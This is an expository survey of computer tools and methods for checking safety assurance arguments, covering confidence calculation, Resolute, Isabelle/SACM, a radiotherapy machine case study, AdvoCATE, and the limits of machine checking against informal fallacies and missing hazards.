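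The weighted average for separate parts of a problem has the opposite fault. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 per cent from a second hazard alone and 10 per cent from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, which gives a weighted average of 90.5 per cent. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system will cope with whichever situation arises. But the chance that all three subclaims are true is at most 80 per cent, because claims together are never more probable than the least probable of them, a rule that participants in the Linda experiment also broke. An assessor who needs to know whether the system handles *every* hazard should therefore not rely on the average.

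Under the new method, deleting H3 from the control-system argument no longer raises confidence, but it doesn't lower it either. With equal weights, three subclaims at 0.95 average 0.95, and multiplying by the side-claim gives 0.94. The result is still 0.94 if the developers delete H3 and divide its weight between H1 and H2. If H3 keeps its third of the weight with nothing to support it, confidence falls to 0.63. Software could prevent the weight from being redistributed by fixing all the weights when the hazard analysis is approved.

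Fixed weights would also deal with one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. When somebody divides a subclaim into ten, the parts should share its original weight, which keeps the average at 72.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call that counterexample contrived and rely instead on assessors to give each smaller part a lower confidence. Their method does respond sensibly to the doubtful hazard list, since confidence in safety falls from 89.9 to 76.5 per cent as confidence in the list falls from 99.9 to 85 per cent.

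Bloomfield and Rushby conclude, by argument and by reworking the examples, that none of the counterexamples defeats the new method. They present no experiment showing that assessors who use the method make better decisions. In their March 2026 version, they still treat the numbers as an additional tool and rely mainly on logical assessment and the investigation of defeaters.

Others continue to develop the approaches that Graydon and Holloway reject. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each element of an argument separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carries all three up to the top claim. An assessor can then distinguish a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one that nobody has investigated, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could describe either. The paper illustrates the method with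 one simple example, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate ten years earlier.

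## Checking an argument against system models and test results

A safety argument can pass every check described so far and still be out of date. In the control-system example, an inspector traced the cables and found that the two protection systems had separate power supplies, which settled a reviewer's objection. Suppose that a year later an engineer connects the secondary system to the primary system's supply, and nobody edits the argument. Clarissa/ASCE still shows the objection as refuted, PVS still finds its proof, and the calculated probability of H2 is still one in a million a year, because the tools' only information about the cables comes from the argument.

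Evidence goes out of date in the same way. The argument may cite a report that version 2.3 of the software passed its tests, although the plant now runs version 2.4. To catch such mismatches, a tool has to compare the argument with something outside it, such as a model of the design, the program code or a fresh run of an analysis.

### Generating the argument from a design model

*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that builds the argument from the design each time somebody runs it. The avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed the tool as part of a US military programme on protecting drones from cyber attack.

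A Resolute user supplies a model of the system and a set of rules. The model is in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), which describes hardware and software components, the connections between them, and which program runs on which processor. The rules state what would justify each kind of claim. For example:

```
memory_protected(p : process) <=
    property_lookup(p, OS) = "seL4"
```

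Here `<=` means "if", not "at most". The rule lets Resolute conclude that other programs cannot alter program `p`'s memory if the model lists `p`'s operating system as seL4, which has strong security protections. A second rule allows the same conclusion if every program in the same physical memory is memory-safe. Resolute creates one subclaim for each of those programs. Adding a program to the model therefore adds a subclaim to the argument, so developers cannot simply forget it, whereas they could forget the branch about H3 in an argument drawn by hand. Rules can also call other analysis tools, which Resolute runs again each time.

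In one example, the claim is that a drone's motor controller receives messages only from the ground station. Only the ground station can send messages that pass a component called Decrypt, so Resolute checks whether everything reaching the motor controller, apart from sensor data, has passed Decrypt. It traces the connections backwards from the motor controller through the navigation software and then the telemetry software to Decrypt, and checks at each connection that nothing can alter the message.

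Gacek and colleagues then added a safety controller to the model, with permission to send commands without going through Decrypt. They left the claims and rules alone. This time the argument failed, and in simplified form the output was:

```
FAILS  Motor control receives only messages from the ground station.
FAILS    Motor control receives only messages that pass Decrypt.
FAILS      Navigation receives only messages that pass Decrypt.
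FAILS        Radio control receives only messages that pass Decrypt.
```

An engineer can trace the failures down to the radio but still has to decide what to change, because the bypass may be deliberate, in which case the claim is wrong rather than the design. As with a failed proof in PVS, the claim may still be true, because in Resolute a lack of support for a claim never counts as evidence against it.

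The method worked reasonably well on a larger design. The model of the real flight software had more than 7,000 lines and seven times as many software components as the simplified one, but very few rules needed changing. The main exception was the rule for tracing messages, which could not handle data that flowed in loops.

Users can write any rules they like in Resolute, and Gacek and colleagues leave it to expert reviewers to decide whether the resulting argument is acceptable. Reviewers should also check the argument's date, because it no longer depends on the model once Resolute has generated it, and a copy filed for certification can go out of date. The Evidential Tool Bus, a related system, addresses this problem for evidence by using timestamps to find analyses older than the current design files and rerunning only those.

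### Claims, evidence and proofs in one document

Most safety cases mix formal results with prose. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) presents Isabelle/SACM, a tool for putting both into a single document that a computer can check. The tool adds commands to the theorem prover Isabelle for writing claims, inferences and evidence in the format of the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an industry standard. The claims are English sentences that can contain links to formal definitions, theorems and proofs.

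Isabelle processes each edit immediately. If an inference cites a claim that does not exist, Isabelle shows an error there and wherever the text refers to that inference. If somebody changes the formal model of the system, Isabelle reruns the proofs that depend on it. Isabelle cannot repeat a laboratory test, so the document can hold only a description of the test with a version and a date.

Isabelle does not check whether the premises of an inference support its conclusion. Nemouchi and colleagues kept the argument outside Isabelle's logic so that the argument could include informal reasoning.

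Nemouchi and colleagues tried the tool on Tokeneer, which controls the door to a secure area. The first of Tokeneer's six security requirements is that the door may unlock only for a user with a valid card and a matching fingerprint, a user whose card carries a valid authorisation certificate, or a guard with an administrator's card. They wrote each operation, such as reading a card or unlocking the door, as a small formal program. They then used Isabelle to prove that these operations preserve certain conditions, for instance that the system waits for a user to enter only if the user has a valid fingerprint or certificate. Finally, they used it to work backwards from "the latch is unlocked" to the states that can lead there, and to prove that the user has the right credentials in all of them.

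The claim that Tokeneer satisfies the first requirement rests on three subclaims:

- The formal model describes Tokeneer accurately.
- The theorem expresses the requirement correctly.
- The theorem is true of the model.

Isabelle proves only the last of these. Nemouchi and colleagues state the other two without arguing for them, and the one about the theorem looks doubtful. The top claim is about the whole requirement, but the proof covers only entry by ordinary users and so leaves out the guard's card. Isabelle accepts the document anyway because it cannot compare the theorem with the English. Even when the proof succeeds, an assessor still has to make that comparison. Nemouchi and colleagues left the other five requirements to future work.

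### Checking a radiotherapy machine

Ernst, Grossman and colleagues at the University of Washington checked a machine that was already treating patients, the Clinical Neutron Therapy System at the university's hospital (*Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System*, 2015). The machine directs a beam of neutrons at tumours that resist conventional radiation. Forty steel leaves shape the beam, and a rotating frame called a gantry lets it enter the patient from any angle. The system had run for 30 years without a major incident, but the hospital's engineers were replacing its control software. Staff can always turn the beam off without it, but a software fault could still leave the beam on at the wrong setting.

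*Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers* (Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues, 2016) builds a safety case for one property of the machine. The beam must turn off if any physical setting moves outside the tolerances in the patient's prescription during treatment, unless the operator has overridden the shut-off. The property does not cover the radiation dose, which the control system must also limit.

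The researchers first described the whole machine in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches for counterexamples. The model states what each component has to do. Each of these statements has a condition in front of it:

`evidence(tool, arguments) => component property`

This resembles Rushby's `good_doc`, but here a tool determines whether the condition is true. The safety case checker runs the named tool on the actual code or documents and records whether it succeeds. Alloy then searches for a sequence of events in which every established property holds but the beam stays on when it should not, and outputs the sequence if it finds one.

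For the angle of the gantry, the argument follows a signal from the sensor to the beam:

| What has to happen | How the researchers established it |
|---|---|
| An embedded computer reports the sensor reading correctly | Manual inspection |
| The network delivers the message | Expert approval |
| The therapy software signals a fault if the reading is out of tolerance | Automatic verifier using an SMT solver, for all possible inputs |
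| The signal reaches the right relay in the industrial controller | Automatic check of the connection |
| Opening that relay cuts power to a particular coil | Automatic check of the controller's program |
| The safety circuit then turns off the beam | Manual inspection of a circuit diagram |

Automatic tools thus covered the two components that the hospital's engineers modify themselves and the link between them. Experts vouched for the embedded computers, the network, the safety circuit and the physical parts. For each, an expert wrote a statement, with their name and the date, explaining what they had inspected and why it supported the property. The tool for manual reviews checks only that the statement is there. In the model, the entry for the embedded computers is named `assume-controllers-ok`.

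Alloy searched all sequences of up to ten events, which Pernsteiner and colleagues considered enough for every known treatment scenario. They also made sure the model allowed ordinary treatment, including cases where the beam stays on because the settings are correct. A model that ruled out all treatment would satisfy the safety property trivially, just as anything follows from contradictory premises. The searches took seconds, and checking the entire case took less than an hour on a laptop. The model and tools came to 2,700 lines of code.

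The detailed model had one clear advantage over uninterpreted symbols, which was that checking it could reveal a missing premise. At first the researchers forgot to state that the network never loses messages. Alloy found a counterexample in which a lost message left the beam on, so they added the premise. The prover in Rushby's version of the control-system argument would not detect such an omission. But Alloy could not determine whether the hospital's network delivers every message, so this became one of the points that experts had to approve.

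### Faults in the software and in the model

Pernsteiner and colleagues report two faults that could have kept the beam on when it should have turned off. One was in the test for the gantry angle. Because 0 and 360 degrees are the same position, the software needed to accept a reading of 360 when the prescription was 0. It used this formula, which Jacky, Banerian and colleagues, in *Automatic Formal Verification for EPICS*, later printed:

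`ABS(A - (360 - B)) <= C`

`A` is the prescribed angle, `B` the measured angle and `C` the tolerance. The left side is 0 when `A` is 0 and `B` is 360, as intended, but it is also 0 when `A` is 160 and `B` is 200, so the software would accept a gantry 40 degrees out of position. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because for any prescribed angle the formula wrongly accepts only a narrow range of readings. The verifier checks every combination, and returned a pair of angles that triggered the fault.

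Jacky and colleagues list this fault among errors that the verifier found after reviews and tests had missed them. According to the 2016 paper, however, the hospital's engineers discovered it first, during the first production run, and told the researchers only that there was a bug involving the gantry angle. The verifier then located it independently, which shows that the method works on a real fault but not that it would have protected a patient.

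The other serious fault was new to the engineers. The therapy software used a library function that selects part of a list. According to the manual, the selection included the last position, but the installed version left it out, and the therapy software worked only because of this discrepancy. With a corrected version of the library, the beam might have stayed on at a wrong setting. Jacky and colleagues report that the engineers made the necessary changes when they installed a newer version.

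A simpler tool found 59 references to records that did not exist in the therapy software. Three came from a misspelled name and would have hidden certain errors from the operator. Another three were harmless leftovers, and the remaining 53 pointed to records on a separate installation and only needed labels.

The researchers also found a mistake in their own model. It included a relay for faults in the gantry and couch, but when they tried to connect this part of the argument to evidence, they could not find the relay's number. The machine had no such relay, because the therapy software handled those faults. Alloy could not have found this mistake, since the relay was consistent with the rest of the model. The researchers found it because they had to link every property to evidence about the actual machine.

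### Rebuilding large arguments after a change

The radiotherapy case covers a single property. Arguments about whole aircraft systems are much larger. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai mention one part of a drone's safety case that has more than 500 elements. They developed the AdvoCATE toolset at NASA's Ames Research Center to automate some of the work on such arguments, and they and their colleagues have used it for real unmanned aircraft.

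AdvoCATE mainly builds arguments by filling in argument patterns with data about the system, such as requirements and formal verification results. The patterns have blanks, like the theories in Assurance 2.0. When a requirement or some code changes, engineers can rerun the verification and regenerate the argument instead of editing hundreds of boxes. Reviewers can concentrate on the pattern, which is usually much smaller than the arguments generated from it.

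AdvoCATE also helps users read and check large arguments. Users can divide an argument into modules, hide lower levels, or view only certain claims, such as those about the most serious hazards. They can specify structural properties for the tool to verify, such as that the argument contains no loops or that a certain type of claim has at least two independent kinds of evidence. Denney and Pai hypothesize that the tool's automation saves effort and prevents badly formed arguments.

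Regenerating an argument from its pattern updates the facts but keeps the same reasoning. If a drone gets a new battery, regeneration can bring in the new test results. But if the battery can fail in a way the pattern's author never considered, the new argument will look complete without addressing that failure. Someone has to check after each change whether the pattern still fits the design.

Recent research, some of it from 2026, has extended automatic updating to robots and to machine-learning systems that developers retrain often. One approach for robots uses templates to turn structured requirements into formulas, runs model checkers and theorem provers on the robot's design, and inserts the results into the safety case as evidence. Other work combines evidence from development with data from operation, so that the argument can change while the system is in use. These methods reduce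 how long an argument stays out of date, but assessors also have to trust the templates and data feeds. A faulty template, for example, could produce the wrong formula after every change.

### Whether the model matches the system

All these tools check an argument against a description of the system. In the slides for their 2016 paper, Pernsteiner and colleagues give the drawback of formal modelling as "Difficult to ensure the model matches the system". Tokeneer's developers, for example, had specified it formally, and an independent assessment had given it a high security rating. Yet Nemouchi and colleagues note that other researchers found defects in the program, partly by testing it under conditions its designers had not anticipated. The Isabelle proof would not reveal such defects because it is about a model adapted from the specification, not the program itself.

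People can at least test a model of software against the software itself. The radiotherapy software runs on EPICS, a framework for controlling scientific instruments, and the verifier relied on a reimplementation of EPICS's behavior. To test their understanding of EPICS, the researchers wrote a separate formal description of the parts they used, based mostly on the manual. They generated more than 20 million small random programs, ran them on the real EPICS and checked whether the formal description allowed the results.

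Jacky and colleagues found dozens of discrepancies. Most arose because the researchers had misread the manual or the code, and others exposed gaps and ambiguities in the manual. For example, the manual did not give the default value of one setting, and the researchers had guessed wrongly. None of the discrepancies they describe affected the therapy software. These results are good evidence about EPICS, but they do not fully validate the safety case, which used a different program as its verifier. The team had tested that verifier by planting errors in programs and confirming that it found them, but had not proved it correct.

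The safety case still depends on physical checks, because the model assumes that the gantry's angle sensor is right on the basis of an expert's signed statement. If the sensor slips by 20 degrees, the software receives the prescribed angle and all the checkers pass, but the beam enters the patient from the wrong direction. Somebody has to measure the gantry itself to discover the fault. The hospital's staff run end-to-end tests on the machine daily, weekly, monthly and yearly, but nobody can run 20 million random trials on a gantry.

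The engineer who moved the secondary protection system to the shared power supply could cause the same problem. A Resolute rule might state that the protection systems are independent if the model gives them different supplies. The argument fails the next time somebody runs Resolute if the engineer has updated the model, but if the engineer has changed the cables and not the model, Resolute rebuilds the old argument and marks it as proved.

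## Faults that machine checking cannot find

When the engineer moved the cables without updating the model, one premise of the argument became false, and no tool could detect it. Reasoning can also be faulty when nothing in the plant has changed. Philosophers divide such faults into formal fallacies, which a program can detect, and informal fallacies, which only someone who understands the terms can detect. The value of machine checking depends partly on which kind occurs in real safety arguments.

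### Formal and informal fallacies

A formal fallacy is a flaw in the form of an argument. It remains visible when somebody replaces every term with a meaningless symbol. Graydon takes a list of eight from a logic textbook:

- Begging the question: the conclusion is also one of the premises.
- Incompatible premises: the premises cannot all be true.
- Contradiction between premise and conclusion: the conclusion denies what a premise asserts.
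- Denying the antecedent: if A then B; not A; therefore not B.
- Affirming the consequent: if A then B; B; therefore A.
- False conversion: all A are B; therefore all B are A.
- Undistributed middle term: all A are C; all B are C; therefore all A are B.
- Illicit distribution of an end term: the conclusion covers a whole class, but the premises covered only part of it. For example, "All pumps have alarms, and no valve is a pump, so no valve has an alarm."

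A prover rejects an argument that affirms the consequent or converts a rule falsely, because the conclusion doesn't follow. But it accepts an argument that begs the question, since every statement follows from itself, and it accepts one with incompatible premises, since anything follows from a contradiction. To find these last two faults, a tool also has to search the argument for loops and check that its premises are consistent.

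Informal fallacies do not show in an argument's form. One is equivocation, described by Aristotle in about 350 BCE, in which a word has different meanings in different parts of the argument. Another is arguing from ignorance, which means accepting a claim because nobody has evidence against it. Graydon points out that good arguments can look very similar to arguments from ignorance. A householder who looks in her garage and sees no car can reasonably conclude that no car is there, but she would be wrong to rule out a gas leak because she saw no gas. The two arguments have the same form, but the second fails because gas is usually invisible.

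### The Desert Bank

Graydon illustrates equivocation with a short program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The version below, with some names changed, concerns a fictional financial institution called the Desert Bank:

```
is_a(desert_bank, bank).
beside(bank, river).
beside(Thing, Place) :- is_a(Thing, Kind), beside(Kind, Place).
```

The first line means that the Desert Bank is a bank, and the second that banks are beside rivers. According to the third, if a thing is of some kind, and things of that kind are beside a place, then the thing is beside that place. Prolog duly concludes:

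`beside(desert_bank, river)`

Anyone reading the program can see that "bank" means a business in the first line and the edge of a river in the second. Prolog treats `bank` as the same symbol in both lines, so the conclusion follows from the three formulas, and a better prover would reach it too. Somebody could repair the program by writing `financial_bank` in one line and `river_bank` in the other, but they would have to notice the double meaning first. A consistency check would help only if somebody had also recorded that the Desert Bank is not beside a river.

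The control-system argument could contain the same fault. Suppose the software team records that the primary and secondary protection systems are `independent`, meaning that different programmers wrote them. The analyst who calculates the probability of hazard H2 needs `independent` to mean that one system's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. A prover would use the software team's fact in the analyst's formula, and the calculated probability could be far too low.

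### What two reviewers found in three safety arguments

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, reported a search for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. They had previously analysed accidents, including an airline crash to which the failure of a low-altitude warning system contributed, and suspected that fallacies were common. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow:

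- a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, of which they reviewed nine pages of GSN diagrams;
- a 22-page case for burying radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation, where the store would have to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years;
- a preliminary study for a safety case covering the whole of European airspace, of which they reviewed two pages of diagrams.

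Two members of the team read all three independently. Each marked any passage whose reasoning seemed faulty and wrote a note explaining the problem. The two then combined their notes and agreed on which ones identified real fallacies in the arguments, without judging whether the systems were safe.

| Kind of fallacy | Aircraft separation | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
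| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The reviewers made separate lists, and the totals imply that only 8 of the 45 faults appeared on both. Each found two ambiguous passages in the aircraft separation case, but not the same two. One reviewer found nothing wrong with the waste case, while the other reported three faults. They later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning.

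Part of this disagreement arose because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated inference after the first few cases. That inference accounted for 15 of the 16 cases of "using the wrong reasons". Counting it once would reduce the total from 45 to 31.

The review shows that published safety cases can contain informal fallacies, but three arguments are too few to show how common such fallacies are. Both airspace cases were also preliminary, and the reviewers expected to find fallacies.

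Graydon concludes that none of the seven kinds of fallacy is strictly formal, although some advocates of formalisation had cited the review as evidence that logical fallacies are common and that tools would catch them. The review is also not a good test of how common formal fallacies are, because safety cases rarely state the rule that connects subclaims to a claim. A reader who finds a gap often can't tell whether the author misapplied a true rule or relied on a false one. Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers of safety arguments. They left out formal fallacies, which they assumed were unlikely because developers can check purely deductive arguments by machine.

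### What formalisation would do to each kind of fault

An author uses the wrong reasons when the premises have little bearing on the claim. In the aircraft separation case, the claim is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight-crew training is valid. Of the four premises offered, only one concerns validity. The other three report that somebody has specified various parts of the training. A developer who wanted to formalise the inference from those three would have to write a rule like this:

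`training_specified IMPLIES training_design_valid`

A prover would apply the rule, although people can specify a training course in full detail and still design it badly.

Formalisation does more about wrong conclusions, because a prover will not derive a conclusion that the formulas don't imply. But the mistake can move into the formulas. Graydon imagines a developer who records the longest time a task can take on the basis of unit tests, which don't establish it. Another might simply assert the faulty inference as a rule:

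`code_reviewed AND unit_tests_passed IMPLIES meets_deadlines`

Somebody makes a hasty inductive generalisation when they draw a conclusion about a whole group from some of its members, for example by inferring from two one-minute flights that a drone's battery will last for eight minutes. Formalisation might move this reasoning from the logic to the document that supports a premise. Otherwise, the developer might write it as a rule, which the prover would accept.

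The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property because its parts do, although the parts can interact. One of the whole-airspace arguments relied on this inference, concluding that the airspace was safe because each geographical area was. Both reviewers objected that it left out what happens between areas, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next one. In a formal version, somebody would have written a rule that "every area is safe" implies "the airspace is safe", and nothing in the symbols would show that aircraft cross boundaries.

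The language faults the reviewers found were ambiguities. Using formal symbols may not remove these, because somebody has to explain in ordinary words what each symbol stands for, and that explanation can be ambiguous too.

Provers are more useful against red herrings, which are irrelevant premises that may distract a reader from a weak argument. PVS lists the axioms that a proof used, so an assessor can see which premises it didn't need. But the list won't expose an irrelevant premise if somebody has added a rule that makes the proof use it. Graydon adds that such a rule could inflate a calculated confidence figure. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method would combine two independent lines of support with 0.90 confidence each into 0.99 confidence, even if one of them had nothing to do with the claim.

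A structural check can find some missing evidence. The waste case gives no evidence for its claim that its treatment of uncertainty is conservative. If the developers had entered this as a separate claim in Clarissa/ASCE, the tool would have flagged it as unsupported. The reviewers also noted that an expert panel had chosen which scenarios to analyse, but that the case did not mention which scenarios the panel had rejected or why. A program could report that gap only if somebody had written a rule requiring a list of rejected scenarios.

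### Searching for informal fallacies by their patterns

*Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* holds that informal fallacies are not "formally characterizable in any useful way". Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, are more hopeful, at least about safety cases, where the same few subjects recur. They read the whole-airspace study that Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed and drew up a vocabulary of predicates, such as `isSafe` and `meetStandard`. Once developers have written their claims in this vocabulary, software can search for suspicious patterns:

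- If the claim that a system is safe rests on the safety of its parts, the software looks for a statement that the parts do not interact. If there isn't one, it reports a fallacy of composition.
- If the argument relies on a standard, the software looks up the standard in a database to see whether it applies to that field.
- If a system is supposed to be safe because a similar system is, the software looks for a statement that the differences are minor.

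The vocabulary also has separate predicates for "safe" and "reliable", which people sometimes use interchangeably.

These checks would be useful reminders. But the composition check tests only whether the statement about interactions is present, so a developer could clear the warning by adding the statement even if it was false. A fixed vocabulary also would not prevent two people from using `isSafe` in different senses, as happened with `bank`.

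Yuan and colleagues left five of the seven kinds of fault in the 2006 review to future work: wrong reasons, wrong conclusions, red herrings, hasty generalisations and omitted evidence. These account for 33 of the 45 faults. They acknowledged that they had not adequately evaluated their method, and suggested running it on the cases that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed, to see whether it finds the same fallacies.

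### What tools cannot verify

A tool can check some premises against a design model or program code, but then the argument depends on further premises about the model or the code. Without relying on information that people have supplied, no tool described so far can establish that:

- the premises are true;
- a list of hazards, components or scenarios is complete;
- the rules that connect subclaims to claims are justified;
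- the developers have included all the important evidence, including evidence against their claims;
- the name of each symbol matches what it stands for;
- the tool itself works correctly.

Whether a premise is good enough can depend on how the argument uses it. Graydon gives the example of execution times measured on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the task. The figures might be adequate for comparing two versions of the task, but not for showing that it meets its deadlines on a busy processor. He concludes that people need to review the formal parts of a partly formal argument as well as the informal parts.

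Symbol names mean nothing to a prover, but they can mislead the people who read its output. If a developer wrote `hazards_complete` for "the hazard workshop took place", the list of axioms would appear to contain a much stronger premise than the evidence supported. The people who modelled the radiotherapy machine avoided this by naming an entry `assume-controllers-ok`, which clearly marks it as an assumption.

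A fault in the checking tool could cause it to accept an invalid argument. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want evidence from formal verification to come with supporting claims about the methods and tools and why people can trust them. A second prover written by different programmers could help catch such a fault by checking the same formulas, but it would not show that they were the right formulas. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that mathematical argument cannot settle whether a formal specification "actually does something useful".

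### Which real defects a tool could find

Fallacies are only one source of doubt about a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* sorts published objections into seven categories. Its researchers searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and added safety arguments they had developed for drones, which gave them six arguments from ten papers. Two researchers classified the objections independently, then agreed on the categories.

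The taxonomy does not separate objections that a tool could raise from those that need a person, but its drone examples make a rough division possible:

| Category | Example | What a tool could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery will not fail if it works correctly | Find the circle, if both halves refer to the same claim |
| Operating context | The battery comes loose in flight | Nothing, unless somebody has listed this fault |
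| Validity of evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence | Compare the recorded test conditions with a list of required ones |
| Requirements | The drone tolerates less radio interference than the pre-flight scan checks for | Compare the two limits, if both are numbers in the formulas |
| System structure | There is no backup transmitter | Search a design model for components without a backup |
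| Deliberate attack | Somebody jams the radio | Nothing, unless somebody has listed this attack |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector | Nothing |

A tool can help most where developers have recorded two facts that it can compare, such as two limits on interference, and least with events that nobody has thought of. The taxonomy cannot show what share of real defects a tool would find, because its sample is small and it does not report how often each kind of defect occurs. The researchers also left it to future studies to test whether the categories help people who review safety cases.

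One logical fallacy is confusing necessary and sufficient conditions, as in the argument that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. Whether a prover would catch this depends on how someone translates the argument into logic. If the formal rule is that every safe drone has such a system, then inferring safety from the system affirms the consequent, and the prover rejects the argument. If the rule is instead that every drone with such a system is safe, the prover accepts the argument because it is valid, even though its premise is false.

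### Putting the assumption where a reader can attack it

Clarissa/ASCE cannot detect informal faults, because it does not interpret claims. To make such faults easier for people to see, Assurance 2.0 restricts arguments to five kinds of step, with side-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that these restrictions make assessment straightforward, in the sense that people know what they have to judge, though the judgement may still be hard.

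Some of the faults from 2006 would be harder to overlook in this format. An argument that divides the airspace into areas would need a side-claim that the safety of each area guarantees the safety of the whole. An author writing that claim might well think of aircraft passing between areas, and if not, a reviewer could object. In the training example, Assurance 2.0 would separate what the evidence is ("somebody has specified the training") from what it means ("the training design is valid"). The weak inference between them would then be a separate step, with a written justification for assessors to examine.

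The format is less effective against red herrings and omitted evidence. A deductive step remains deductive when someone adds an irrelevant subclaim, and a side-claim does not usually reveal that the developers left out an unfavourable test result.

Gaps in the list of hazards are harder to find, because no format can supply a hazard that nobody has thought of. Greenwell and colleagues give an example of arguing from ignorance in which the developers claim to have identified all credible hazards because no evidence exists of any others. They explain that this is a fallacy because the developers do not mention any search for such evidence, and that it would not be one if the developers could cite a sufficiently exhaustive search.

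In Assurance 2.0, the developers have to support the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete or declare it as an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evidence of a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, applied diligently, might be enough. The developers would then be arguing from a search rather than simply from ignorance. But evidence of how the team worked does not prove that the plant has no other hazards. The inductive step that Graydon considers unavoidable remains, and experts still have to judge whether the search was exhaustive enough.

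Suppose that a fire in a cable duct could disable both protection systems in the control-system example, and that the hazard analysis missed it. If no reviewer thinks of it either, Clarissa/ASCE reports that the structure is valid and that there are no active defeaters, just as it would if the list of hazards were complete.

Suppose one reviewer has seen such a fire at another plant. In Holloway's original version, the system is safe because the developers have dealt with all the *identified* hazards. The reviewer's objection doesn't contradict that premise, because nobody had identified the fire. The developers could correctly answer that everything in their hazard log is under control. In the Assurance 2.0 version, her objection contradicts the side-claim that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, alone or in combination. Once she attaches a defeater to that side-claim, the top claim is unsupported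 until somebody deals with the objection. The words "in combination" might also prompt a reviewer who has never seen a cable fire to ask what could disable both systems together.

That benefit depends on people reading the side-claim critically. Nearly the same sentence would fit any argument that covers a list of hazards, so developers could copy it and its evidence of diligence from one case to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment showing that reviewers find more missing hazards when the assumption is explicit. If the fire did happen, though, investigators could identify the false side-claim and examine the evidence that had persuaded people to accept it.

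## What human assessors judge, and whether machine checking helps them

Even if the structural check finds no gaps in the control-system case, the solver no contradictions and the calculator no errors, an assessor still has to decide whether to accept the system. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this work differs from the developers'. Assessors review the argument rather than rebuild it, and they may also commission independent analyses that produce new evidence, or write their own "sentencing statement" on the case. Their practice varies between industries, for example between nuclear power and airliner certification.

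### Whether a step holds

For each step, the assessor has to decide whether the written justification shows that the side-claim and subclaims guarantee the parent claim. One way to check this is to look for a situation in which the side-claim and subclaims are all true but the parent claim is false.

An argument might infer "The installed software eliminates H1" from "The design eliminates H1" and the side-claim that the developers built the software from that design. An assessor might imagine a technician changing a setting after installation. The subclaim and side-claim would still be true, but the installed software may no longer prevent H1, so the side-claim needs to cover the settings as well. An SMT solver also looks for counterexamples, but only among the possibilities that the formulas describe, while the assessor can draw on knowledge of what technicians do.

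Long steps in a safety argument are harder to justify than short ones. For the three most critical levels of aircraft software, DO-178C requires developers to write high-level requirements and then more detailed low-level ones. For Level D, where less is at stake, it requires only the high-level requirements, so the argument has to go from the program to those requirements in one step. Bloomfield and Rushby expect developers to have difficulty justifying the side-claim for that step.

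In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose putting such justifications in a separate "confidence argument". For each inference, piece of context and item of evidence, developers would have to show that there are grounds for believing it, that they have identified the remaining uncertainties, and that those uncertainties are too small to cause concern. Writers usually mix this material with the safety argument, and Hawkins and colleagues blame this for long, rambling cases containing evidence added "just in case". They argue that separating the two would direct reviewers to the weakly supported parts.

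### Something measured and something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby call the claim about what the evidence is "something measured" and the claim about what it means "something useful". For example, the measured claim might be that the developers reviewed the requirements, and the useful claim might be that the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour.

They illustrate the gap with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and asked its Statistical Research Group in New York. Examiners had counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from combat:

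| Part of the plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of the plane | 1.80 |

The examiners had seen only the planes that survived, so they had measured how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down. Of the three named parts, the fuselage had the most damage, which seems to support the claim that armour would do most good there. But planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the figures because they had crashed. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no bullet holes.

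Wald's conclusion also depends on the premise that enemy fire hit the engines about as often, per square foot, as the rest of the plane. If gunners had rarely hit the engines, that could explain the low figure even if engine hits were no deadlier than others. In an Assurance 2.0 argument, this premise would be a side-claim, and an assessor would want to see support for it.

The same fault could affect hazard H2. Suppose the fault tree takes its valve failure rate from a repair workshop's records. Valves destroyed by an explosion would never have reached the workshop, so the records could leave out the failures that matter most.

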